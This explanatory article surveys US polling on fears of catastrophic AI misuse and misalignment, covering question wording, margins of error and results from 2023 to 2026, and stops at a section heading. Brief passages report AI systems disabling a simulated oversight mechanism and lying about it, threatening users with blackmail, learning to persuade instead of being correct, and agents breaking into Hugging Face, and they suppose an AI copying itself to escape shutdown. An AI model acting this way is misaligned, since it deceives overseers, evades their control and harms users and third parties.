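# Public concern about catastrophic AI misuse and misalignment

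## What misuse and misalignment mean, and how polls measure worry

Many researchers take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of society or human extinction. They mostly consider two kinds, misuse and misalignment. In a misuse catastrophe, people use AI to do great harm on purpose, for instance by building a biological weapon with its help. In a misalignment catastrophe, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human values, and people fail to stop it. Pollsters now ask the public about both, most often in the United States. Their questions vary widely, so readers need to know what a question named and which replies it allowed in order to interpret the answers.

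### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm people cause on purpose with the help of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this "malicious use". For example, someone with no laboratory training who wants to spread a disease might ask a chatbot why a virus culture keeps dying and get a correct answer.

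Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human values. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless laboratory case in which researchers trained an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to reach a goal) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of collecting the coin, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved. The same kind of mistake would be much more serious in a system that runs a power grid.

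Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. This would happen if, for example, a system copied itself onto computers its operators could not reach and kept running after they switched off the original. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a misaligned system can still be under control. An early version of one leading chatbot sometimes threatened its users with blackmail, which no one had intended, but its developer could still change it.

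Some cases are mixed. For example, a thief could tell an AI agent to empty one company's accounts, and the agent could do so, then break into several hospitals the thief never mentioned and stop responding to the thief's commands. The theft is misuse, the hospital attacks go beyond anyone's instructions, and the thief has lost control of the agent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They put harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under one heading, and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident under another. They concede in a footnote that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. People answering an opinion poll have to choose a category for such cases and can't qualify their choice.

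Saeri and colleagues used "catastrophic" broadly, to cover more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. A society could survive a loss of that size without collapsing.

### The two arguments in steps

The case for worrying about catastrophic misuse has three steps:

- **M1.** AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lacked them.
- **M2.** Some of those people will use these abilities.
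- **M3.** Safeguards and defences will not stop them all.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors, supports the first and last steps. It reports that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some standard tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards.

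M1 is still open to dispute, because a high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also give the counterargument that an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out a complex procedure by hand. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or mainly speeds up people who already have the skills. M1, as worded, covers only help to novices.

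M2 is a claim about human motives, so testing AI models cannot settle it. The evidence comes from lesser harms and does not show whether anyone would attempt mass killing. AI developers report that attackers, some linked to states, use their models in cyber operations, and Casper and Mindermann describe steep growth in cyberattacks and in AI-generated sexual abuse material.

For M3, the safeguards inside AI models are only one part of the defence. Researchers have got past them simply by claiming to need the information for legitimate work, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers the developer has published) can remove them. Outside the model, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. M3 requires only one attacker to get past all of these defences.

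The misalignment argument is longer:

- **A1.** AI will match or exceed human ability.
- **A2.** Its goals can differ from those its makers intended.
- **A3.** It may resist or escape control.
- **A4.** The result could be catastrophic.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the AI system has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and self-copying. These conditions do not quite require A1, because a system could have all of these capabilities and still be worse than a person at other work. Someone could therefore reject A1 and consistently fear what comes after it.

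The coin experiment supports A2, and so does research in which AI systems were trained on people's feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not give more right answers. There is also laboratory evidence for A3. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Casper and Mindermann, writing five months after the International AI Safety Report came out, call such behaviour a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. The main dispute is over how far it would carry over to systems outside the laboratory. Experts disagree most sharply about A4. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger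 in time.

Each argument holds only if all its steps are true. Suppose someone gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are true. The chance that all three misuse steps are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the chance that all four misalignment steps are true is about 41%. A survey could therefore find broad agreement with each step and widespread doubt about the conclusion, without anyone contradicting themselves.

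### Four levels of detail

Survey questions differ in how specific they are about the dangers of AI. **Level 1** questions mention AI but no particular danger, so they measure general worry. For example, Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good, and also offers "equal amounts" as an answer. A person who chooses "more harm" may have lost work to AI, dislike it in schools, or expect it to end the world.

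A **level 2** question names an outcome but not how it would happen. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. One respondent may picture a terrorist using a chatbot, and another an AI system that has escaped human control. From this level upwards, polls measure specific worry, which is concern about a danger named in the question.

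**Level 3** adds a type of cause. In the same poll, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This is close to the distinction between misuse and misalignment, but not identical, because a criminal could also deploy an autonomous agent.

At **level 4**, the question describes a scenario. In a short example from a survey for Yahoo, YouGov asked respondents how likely it was that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", according to the technology site Android Central. The question describes a course of events but leaves out who released the system, what it did and who died, which a fuller scenario would include. It covers roughly A1 to A3 but not A4, so a person can call it very likely without expecting a disaster.

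Extra detail in a poll question can shift answers in either direction. It may bring to mind a danger the respondent had never considered. But it also narrows the event, and a particular kind of attack cannot be more likely than an attack of some kind, although respondents sometimes judge it to be.

Some questions fall between levels. One item in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) concerned "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control", which could equally describe a runaway AI system or a stock market crash. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for an early survey of 2,000 American adults by AI governance researchers, includes an item on "intended or unintended consequences" of AI that cause widespread harm. Because this item combines misuse and misalignment, analysts cannot separate concern about one from concern about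 the other.

### Four ways to ask

A **concern question** asks how worried someone is. Quinnipiac's question on human survival, for example, offered four answers, from very concerned to not concerned at all. A **likelihood question** asks how probable someone thinks an event is. The same person can seem much more worried on one than on the other. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone has good reason to be very concerned, but would correctly answer "unlikely" to a likelihood question.

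A careful likelihood question has to specify a time period and define its answer choices. GovAI's questionnaire set a limit of ten years and tied each phrase to a number, so that "unlikely" meant a 5–20% chance and "very likely" meant more than 95%. A second question asked how large the damage would be, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. With looser wording, people may describe the same chance as "somewhat likely" or "unlikely", and someone who expects disaster in 2060 cannot tell whether to count it.

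In a **forced choice**, people pick one of several options, as in Quinnipiac's comparison of human misuse with autonomous agents. The answers rank the dangers but don't measure how worried people are about each. Unless they decline to answer, someone who is very worried about both has to pick one, and so does someone who has never thought about either.

**Open-ended questions** let people reply in their own words. They are the best guide to salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. However, someone must sort the replies afterwards. A reply like "robots taking over" is easy to classify, but "AI in the wrong hands" could mean a terrorist, a government or a technology company. Questions that ask people to rank issues also measure salience, though the listed options prompt people to some extent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) used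 a poll with one question about the likelihood of extinction and another about voters' top two issues, so the two measures can be compared in the same people.

### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

Pollsters interview a sample and draw conclusions about a population. For a probability sample, they invite people at random. The Pew Research Center (2026) recruits members of its American Trends Panel this way and then surveys them repeatedly, mostly online. Other polls use people who have signed up to take surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) uses an online sample of such people, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region.

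No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those from underrepresented groups more and those from overrepresented groups less. If women make up 600 of 1,000 respondents but half the population, each woman's answer gets a weight of 0.83 and each man's gets 1.25. Pollsters usually weight by several traits at once. CBS News (2026), polling with YouGov, used gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting often changes the results only slightly. In GovAI's survey, it moved the share of respondents who had taken a college computing course from 25.05% to 24.73%.

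The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth because chance picked these people and not others. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of respondents and p the share who gave a certain answer. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. Take 1,277 respondents, the size of one Reuters/Ipsos poll, and suppose they split evenly. Then p(1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 1.96 × √(0.25/1,277) is about 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. An even split gives the widest margin. If 90% gave the same answer, it would shrink to 1.6 points.

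Halving the margin takes four times as many people because the formula uses the square root of the sample size. Pew surveyed 5,119 people, almost exactly four times 1,277, and the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points. Pew reports 1.6 because it weights its responses, and a sample in which some answers count for more than others is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Pollsters express this loss of precision as a design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 and raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of 4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 likely voters, where the simple formula would give 3.1.

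Margins of error are wider for subgroups than for the full sample. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, reports a margin of 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults in one survey and 8.7 for the 219 who lean towards neither party. Ipsos (2026) gives 2.8 points for a full sample of 1,271 and 5.5 for the Democrats in it. Margins also widen when each person sees only some of the questions. GovAI showed each of its 2,000 respondents five of fifteen global risks, so only 573 rated AI. The margin for the difference between two polls of similar size is also wider than the margin for either poll. If two simple random samples of 1,277 people are each split almost evenly, a gap of less than about 3.9 points between them could easily be chance.

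All these margins of error cover only chance in the choice of respondents. They leave out the effects of question wording, which may well be the larger problem for AI. Gallup's question about harm and good has a middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) offered none in a similar question about AI in education, which asked whether it would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good". The shares who choose "more harm" are therefore not comparable, however many people answer. The margins also leave out the effects of people refusing to take part or clicking through without reading. The AI Policy Institute tries to deal with careless answers by including attention checks in its weights.

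Bias from self-selected panels is harder to correct. People who sign up for online surveys may use or read about AI more than other people do, and weighting by age and education will not remove that difference. Rutgers also weights by internet use, which should help somewhat. But if worry is five points more common among panel members than among other people of the same age, sex and education, interviewing ten thousand members will not reduce that five-point error.

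## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI might end the human race, usually without mentioning how. Between a quarter and three quarters of respondents have given a worried answer, depending on the question. Most pollsters asked their question only once, so few of these polls can show whether worry is growing. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, calls comparable opinion data on AI rare and counts two recurring surveys by the polling firm YouGov, on jobs and on machine intelligence, among the exceptions. YouGov has also asked about extinction at least eight times in three and a half years.

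### YouGov's question from 2023 to 2026

In early April 2023, YouGov first asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI bringing about "the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The respondents had just answered two other questions, one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one on a pause in AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It changed the order of the questions and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

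Concern then fell before rising again. YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned on 20 November 2023. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports 36% among 1,110 adults in the wave from 27 November to 3 December 2024. The figure was 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% among 1,112 citizens on 27–30 June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% among 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

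Each of the recent waves has a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two waves must exceed nearly six points to be statistically significant. The rise between March and June 2025 barely passes that threshold. The nine-point rise from the end of 2024 to the spring of 2026 is less likely to be due to chance, but it only returned concern to its April 2023 level. In the meantime, AI systems had become far more capable, and most Americans had tried a chatbot.

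The share of people who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. The share who were concerned hardly changed. Some of the extra uncertainty may come from the questionnaire. The 2026 respondents reached the extinction question after a long series of others about AI, including a list of harms that ran from deepfakes to weapons and a question on whether AI systems would become conscious.

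### The gap between liberals and conservatives

In April 2023, age divided Americans on this question and politics barely did. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Liberals and conservatives were three points apart that year, with conservatives slightly more worried. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, the gap is 17 points in the other direction:

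| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals. A sample of 1,100 might include about 300 liberals. With weighting like YouGov's in April 2026, the margin of error for a group that size would be about seven points, and the margin for a difference between two such groups would be about ten. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from chance.

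If a quarter of adults call themselves liberal, the 19-point rise among liberals would by itself add nearly five points to the national figure.

### Three polls with other wordings

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults online on 23–27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Android Central reported the result as most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity one day. Respondents had first answered a long set of questions on AI in daily life, including whether AI-made content had ever fooled them (56% said yes), whether they felt addicted to chatbots, and whether they could imagine a romance with one. It is hard to guess which way these questions would push answers about the end of humanity.

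For Politico's poll on the size of the risk, Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none, leaving about 15% who gave no view. The published margin of error of 2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it doesn't account for weighting.

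The headline depends on which answers on that scale one counts. Only 37% chose one of the top two. The labels are also inconsistent, since "almost certain" describes a probability, while "moderate" and "significant" could describe either the probability of the disaster or how seriously to take it. A person who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call that moderate, or significant, given what is at stake.

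The AI Policy Institute conducted the oldest of the three polls, surveying American voters in 2023. It reported that 76% believed AI "could eventually pose a threat" to humanity's existence. Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) were almost equally likely to say so. It also reported that 86% believed AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event".

Side by side, the results look like this:

| Date | Pollster and sample | What the question named | Response scale | Result |
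|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 46% (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 US citizens | Same, after an "impossible" option | Concern | 46% (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, same people | AI ending humanity | Likelihood | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute, US voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Reported as "believe" | 76% |
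| 2023 | AI Policy Institute, US voters | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | Reported as "believe" | 86% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 US adults | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 43% (18% very, 25% somewhat) |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov in MarketingProfs, 1,110 US adults | Same | Concern | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov, US adults | Same | Concern | 37% |
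| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 US citizens | Same | Concern | 43% (16% very, 27% somewhat) |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 US adults | AI will destroy humanity | Likelihood | 53% likely |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 US citizens | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 45% (18% very, 27% somewhat) |
| September 2026 | YouGov, US liberals and conservatives | Same | Concern | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
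| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico in The Express Tribune, 2,064 US adults | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Size of risk | 63% at least moderate |

Only the rows with YouGov's concern question form a series. Some of their samples cover all adults and others only citizens, but this should matter little because the two groups overlap heavily. The questions asked before the concern question also varied. The September 2026 row is comparable with the 2023 figures for liberals and conservatives, but its 61% is not comparable with the 45% of all citizens in April.

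The two likelihood results, both from the same firm's panel, appear to show a rise from 44% in 2023 to 53% in 2025. But "destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "end humanity". A respondent might say that AI is destroying humanity by making people lonely or stupid, and still expect the species to survive. Results also differ by more than nine points between likelihood questions. Jain reports that only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll seven months after Yahoo's, and opinion is unlikely to have halved in that time. Differences in wording ("destroy" or "extinct"), population (all adults or registered voters) and answer options probably explain more of the gap than a change in opinion does.

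Politico's result has no earlier wave for comparison. The difference between 86% at the top of the table and 63% at the bottom is not evidence that concern fell, since a "catastrophic event" could be a plane crash, which would not threaten humanity.

### Whether the wording inflates the numbers

Critics of these polls object that pollsters prompt people to express concern by asking worrying questions. This objection covers several effects, and the evidence differs for each.

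Asking people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause" extinction assumes that extinction is possible. Respondents who have never thought about it learn from the question that others have, and those who find the idea absurd can only answer "not at all concerned". YouGov designed its second poll of April 2023 partly to address this. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked about concern only if respondents had not answered "impossible". One in ten gave that answer. Concern as a share of all respondents stayed at 46%, so the people who answered "impossible" would probably have said they were unconcerned anyway.

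This is good evidence, but several things changed between the two polls. In the second, people also considered whether humanity would end within ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million years, and rated eight other causes of extinction alongside AI. These questions could have raised concern by about as much as the "impossible" option lowered it. To separate the effects, the firm would have had to randomly assign people to versions that differed in only one respect.

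YouGov tested the effect of wording on another question in the same poll, about a six-month pause in some AI development. One third of respondents saw only the question, and 57% of them supported a pause. Another third also read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, and 61% supported it. The last third read the critics' case as well, and 60% supported it. With about 330 people in each group, chance could produce gaps of that size. The wording that got 61% support had got 69% in the first poll, when the leaders' letter was fresh news and the surrounding questions were different. Timing and context seem to have mattered more than the arguments in the question. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". However, people may hold firmer views on a policy such as a pause than on the end of the world.

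Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Early in the second poll, before any cause had come up, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. The label fits only loosely, because people can be more concerned about nuclear war than about an unspecified end without thinking it more probable. The effect is small for AI, at 46%, only three points above the general figure. A more recent comparison also shows a small effect. In a survey published by March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, four points fewer than were concerned about AI a short time later, although AI is itself a technology. Both the three-point and four-point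 differences could be due to chance.

A subtler problem lies in the word "concerned". A respondent may take the question to be about how bad extinction would be, and answer "very concerned" while thinking it almost impossible. If most people read it that way, every cause of extinction would get about the same score, because the outcome is the same each time. The scores in April 2023 were in fact far apart:

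| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

Respondents were clearly judging more than how bad the outcome would be, but their concern did not closely follow probability either. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million, yet more than a third of Americans said they were concerned about it. It is therefore safest to use the 46% figure for AI to rank it against other threats. In 2023, Americans ranked AI well above asteroids and aliens as a threat to humanity, and well below nuclear war.

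The objection about "could" is stronger. A person who gives extinction a chance of one in a thousand can consistently agree that AI could end humanity and deny that it is likely to. In the second YouGov poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 10% thought it impossible, and the other 46% either called it unlikely or did not know. Most of that 46% would not say that AI *will* end humanity, but many of them may agree that it *could*. The AI Policy Institute's 76% falls between the 44% who found extinction likely and the 90% who did not rule it out, as one would expect of a "could" question. The institute's wording was also easier to agree with because it asked about a "threat" to humanity's existence rather than its end, and the word "eventually" removed any deadline. Its other question was easier still. Almost anyone can accept that AI could at some point accidentally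 cause some kind of catastrophe, so the 14% who did not agree are perhaps more surprising than the 86% who did.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 question, to which 73% gave a concerned answer, also uses both "could" and "threaten". Politico's question uses "could", but the word is less of a problem there because respondents also had to say how large the risk was.

The last effect is the habit of agreeing. Some people say yes to whatever a pollster reads out, to be polite or to finish sooner, and this matters most when the only answers are "agree" and "disagree". In its 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute reported that 70% of voters agreed with a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing is easy, and listing AI with those two risks makes the danger sound established. YouGov's scale leaves less room for the habit because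 people have to choose a degree of concern, but it doesn't remove it. In April 2023, one in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens. Some of these may be anxious people who meant every answer, so the share who were merely going along is probably lower.

### How the polls' defenders reply

The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the results of its polls. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes an organisation that "educates policymakers and the public about the urgent need" for AI policy. The attention checks in its recent polls should limit the influence of respondents who agree without reading, but not of those who read carefully and grant that AI "could" do harm.

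The best evidence for YouGov's result is its own retest and a poll by another company, Conjointly, which asked the same question and got similar results. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, was willing to take the 46% "at face value". It concluded that people who warn about extinction from AI may not need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. The figure can support that modest conclusion. Even if some respondents were only being agreeable, just 10% called extinction from AI impossible, so it is no longer a fringe idea.

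Another criticism, harder to answer, is that most respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one, so their answers are easy to sway and do not affect how they vote. The steadiness of YouGov's results does not refute this, because individuals could answer almost at random each time and the total could still be about 40% in every wave. Defenders of the polls can reply that people form views on most political subjects only when the subject comes up, and that the polls show the likely first reaction to this one.

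YouGov's panel is self-selected, which could also push the figures up, whatever the wording. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the panel had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few non-users, the national figure would be 2.6 points too high. That error is smaller than the gap between the "could" and "will" wordings, but it would affect every wave.

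These checks suggest that YouGov's question is fairly sound, though its presupposition and respondents' tendency to agree may raise the result by a few points. The AI Policy Institute's figures of 76% and 86% show that few voters in 2023 ruled out a disaster, but they are of little use as a measure of worry.

### What the news of September 2026 can explain

Politico's poll came when AI's dangers were in the news. In the week before it, Landymore recounts, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day Politico released its results, The Express Tribune carried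 a report that the agents had probed the site for weaknesses two months before the attack.

These events probably affected the answers. The respondents had just heard prominent people in the industry warn of the danger the poll asked about, and about half of them thought AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But without an August poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether the 63% would have been 60% or 45% before the resignation. The belief that the warnings are sincere is also weak evidence of an effect, because people who already feared AI would be more likely to believe the warnings.

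Changes in the polls before the break-in and the resignation must have had other causes. YouGov's national figure rose from 36% at the end of 2024 to 45% in April 2026, before either event. Yahoo's 53%, from 2025, also predates both. Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general during the first part of that period. The share who told YouGov they expected its effects on society to be negative grew from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

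The 19-point rise among liberals is harder to date because the published comparison covers only 2023 and September 2026. Part of the political gap seems to have opened before the summer. A YouGov survey published by March 2026 found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. In 2023, neither YouGov's poll nor the AI Policy Institute's had shown the left more worried than the right. The comparison is rough because party is not the same as ideology and the 2026 question did not mention AI. Still, events in July and September can't easily explain a nine-point gap that existed in the spring.

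The news may have affected conservatives even though their line is flat. National concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and conservatives may well have shared in the fall. If so, their concern has risen since, but comparing only the two end points hides the rise. They may also have heard the news and discounted it. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, according to The Express Tribune, and many of his supporters could be following his lead.

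The size of the partisan divide in September depended on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, against 60% of Trump voters. Landymore notes that the 17% who were "almost certain" split evenly between the two camps. A few days later, on 18–21 September, a poll for *The Economist* asked how serious the risks of AI were, without naming extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, compared with 10 between Harris and Trump voters in Politico's poll. Republicans may be more willing to say that AI could destroy humanity than to agree with a general complaint about a technology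 their president champions.

To isolate the effect of the resignation or the break-in, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question in the days before and after each event. YouGov's spring and September waves are about five months apart, and the break-in, the resignation, the call for a slowdown and a midterm election campaign all happened within a few months of one another.

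## Polls that separate harmful use from AI acting on its own

In the autumn of 2026, several American polls asked about specific causes of harm from AI, which questions about extinction alone cannot separate. When people had to choose, more said they were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm. When they could rate each danger separately, most also worried about AI acting on its own.

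### Quinnipiac's choice between humans and agents

In the most direct comparison, published on 30 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether they were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or about autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Humans using AI to harm humanity | 52% |
| Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | 33% |
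| No harm to humanity (respondents volunteered this) | 2% |
| No opinion | 12% |

Among people who picked one of the two dangers, 61% picked harmful use by humans over AI acting on its own. In the same poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which add up to the 73% in the headline. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

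The usual margin of error applies to a single share, so it cannot show whether the 19-point gap between 52% and 33% could be due to chance. For two answers to the same question, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error that chance produces) is

√((p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²)/n),

where p1 and p2 are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error.

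This is larger than the standard error for the same two shares in separate polls. In a single poll, someone who picks one answer can't pick the other. A sample that happens to include too many people who fear human use will therefore usually include too few who fear autonomous agents, and both errors widen the gap. To allow for this, the formula adds 2 × p1 × p2 to the sum of the two variances, p1(1 − p1) and p2(1 − p2).

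For a sample of 1,397 adults, the size that HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives for Quinnipiac's AI poll of March 2026, the calculation is:

- p1 + p2 = 0.52 + 0.33 = 0.85
- (p1 − p2)² = 0.19² = 0.0361
- √((0.85 − 0.0361)/1,397) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points
- 1.96 × 2.4 = a margin of about 4.7 points

The 19-point gap is four times that margin. Weighting would widen the margin, to about 6.1 points if the design effect were 1.67, as in the Annenberg survey. The exact sample size hardly matters, because a gap this large would exceed its margin even in a simple random sample of 90 people. If the 12% with no opinion had all picked autonomous agents, human use would still lead by 52% to 45%.

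Answer order can also affect a forced choice, since some people favour whichever answer they hear first or last. Pollsters can cancel this out by reversing the order for half the sample, as AP-NORC Center (2026) did that month for a question on whether the country was heading in the right direction. Only a very large order effect could produce a gap of 19 points.

### What a forced choice hides

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the poll that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. But a forced choice only ranks the dangers, so someone slightly more concerned about human use counts the same as someone concerned about nothing else.

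In a forced choice, more people can pick human use even if average worry about agents is higher. As a made-up example, suppose the 52% who chose human use would rate their worry about it at 9 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous agents at 8, while the 33% who chose agents would rate agents at 9 and human use at 3. Average worry across the two groups would then be 6.7 for human use and 8.4 for agents, despite human use's 19-point lead in the forced choice. There is no reason to think that real opinion looks like this, but answers to Quinnipiac's question would not reveal it if it did.

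The people who picked a danger also include some who were not very worried. A quarter of respondents said they were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about a threat to human survival, but only 14% declined to pick one of the two dangers. At least a tenth of all adults must therefore have picked a danger despite saying they had little or no concern about human survival. They may have had a lesser harm in mind, or they may have answered literally and named the larger of two small concerns.

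Many people who put human use first also worry about extinction. Only 27% of respondents were unconcerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival or gave no view, so at least 25% of all adults both chose human use and had this concern. This does not show that they fear AI acting on its own, because the survival question did not specify how the threat would arise.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, gives better evidence on that point because respondents did not have to rank their worry about AI acting on its own against another danger. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although this was not the most common worry in the poll. Twelve days later, only a third of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll chose autonomous agents as the greater concern. If both polls represent the country reasonably well, at least one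 adult in six worries about AI acting on its own but would not name it as the greater concern, so the forced choice makes these people look unworried about it.

With separate ratings, pollsters can also count the people who worry about both dangers. If they publish only the two totals, readers can still work out limits for the overlap. Suppose 70% worry about misuse and 60% about AI acting on its own. The shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must worry about both, and as many as 60% could. At the lower limit, 40% worry only about misuse and 30% only about AI acting on its own. At the upper limit, everyone who worries about AI acting on its own also worries about misuse, and another 10% worry only about misuse.

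These two publics could give similar answers to a forced choice. But a campaign against AI-assisted terrorism and one against runaway AI systems would appeal to partly separate audiences in the first public, and mostly to the same people in the second.

Separate ratings also have a weakness, because they let people say that everything is worrying, as one in ten did with YouGov's nine causes of extinction in 2023. A forced choice removes that option. Pollsters would learn the most by asking people to rate each danger, then asking those who rated both the same which worried them more.

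### Five risks in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

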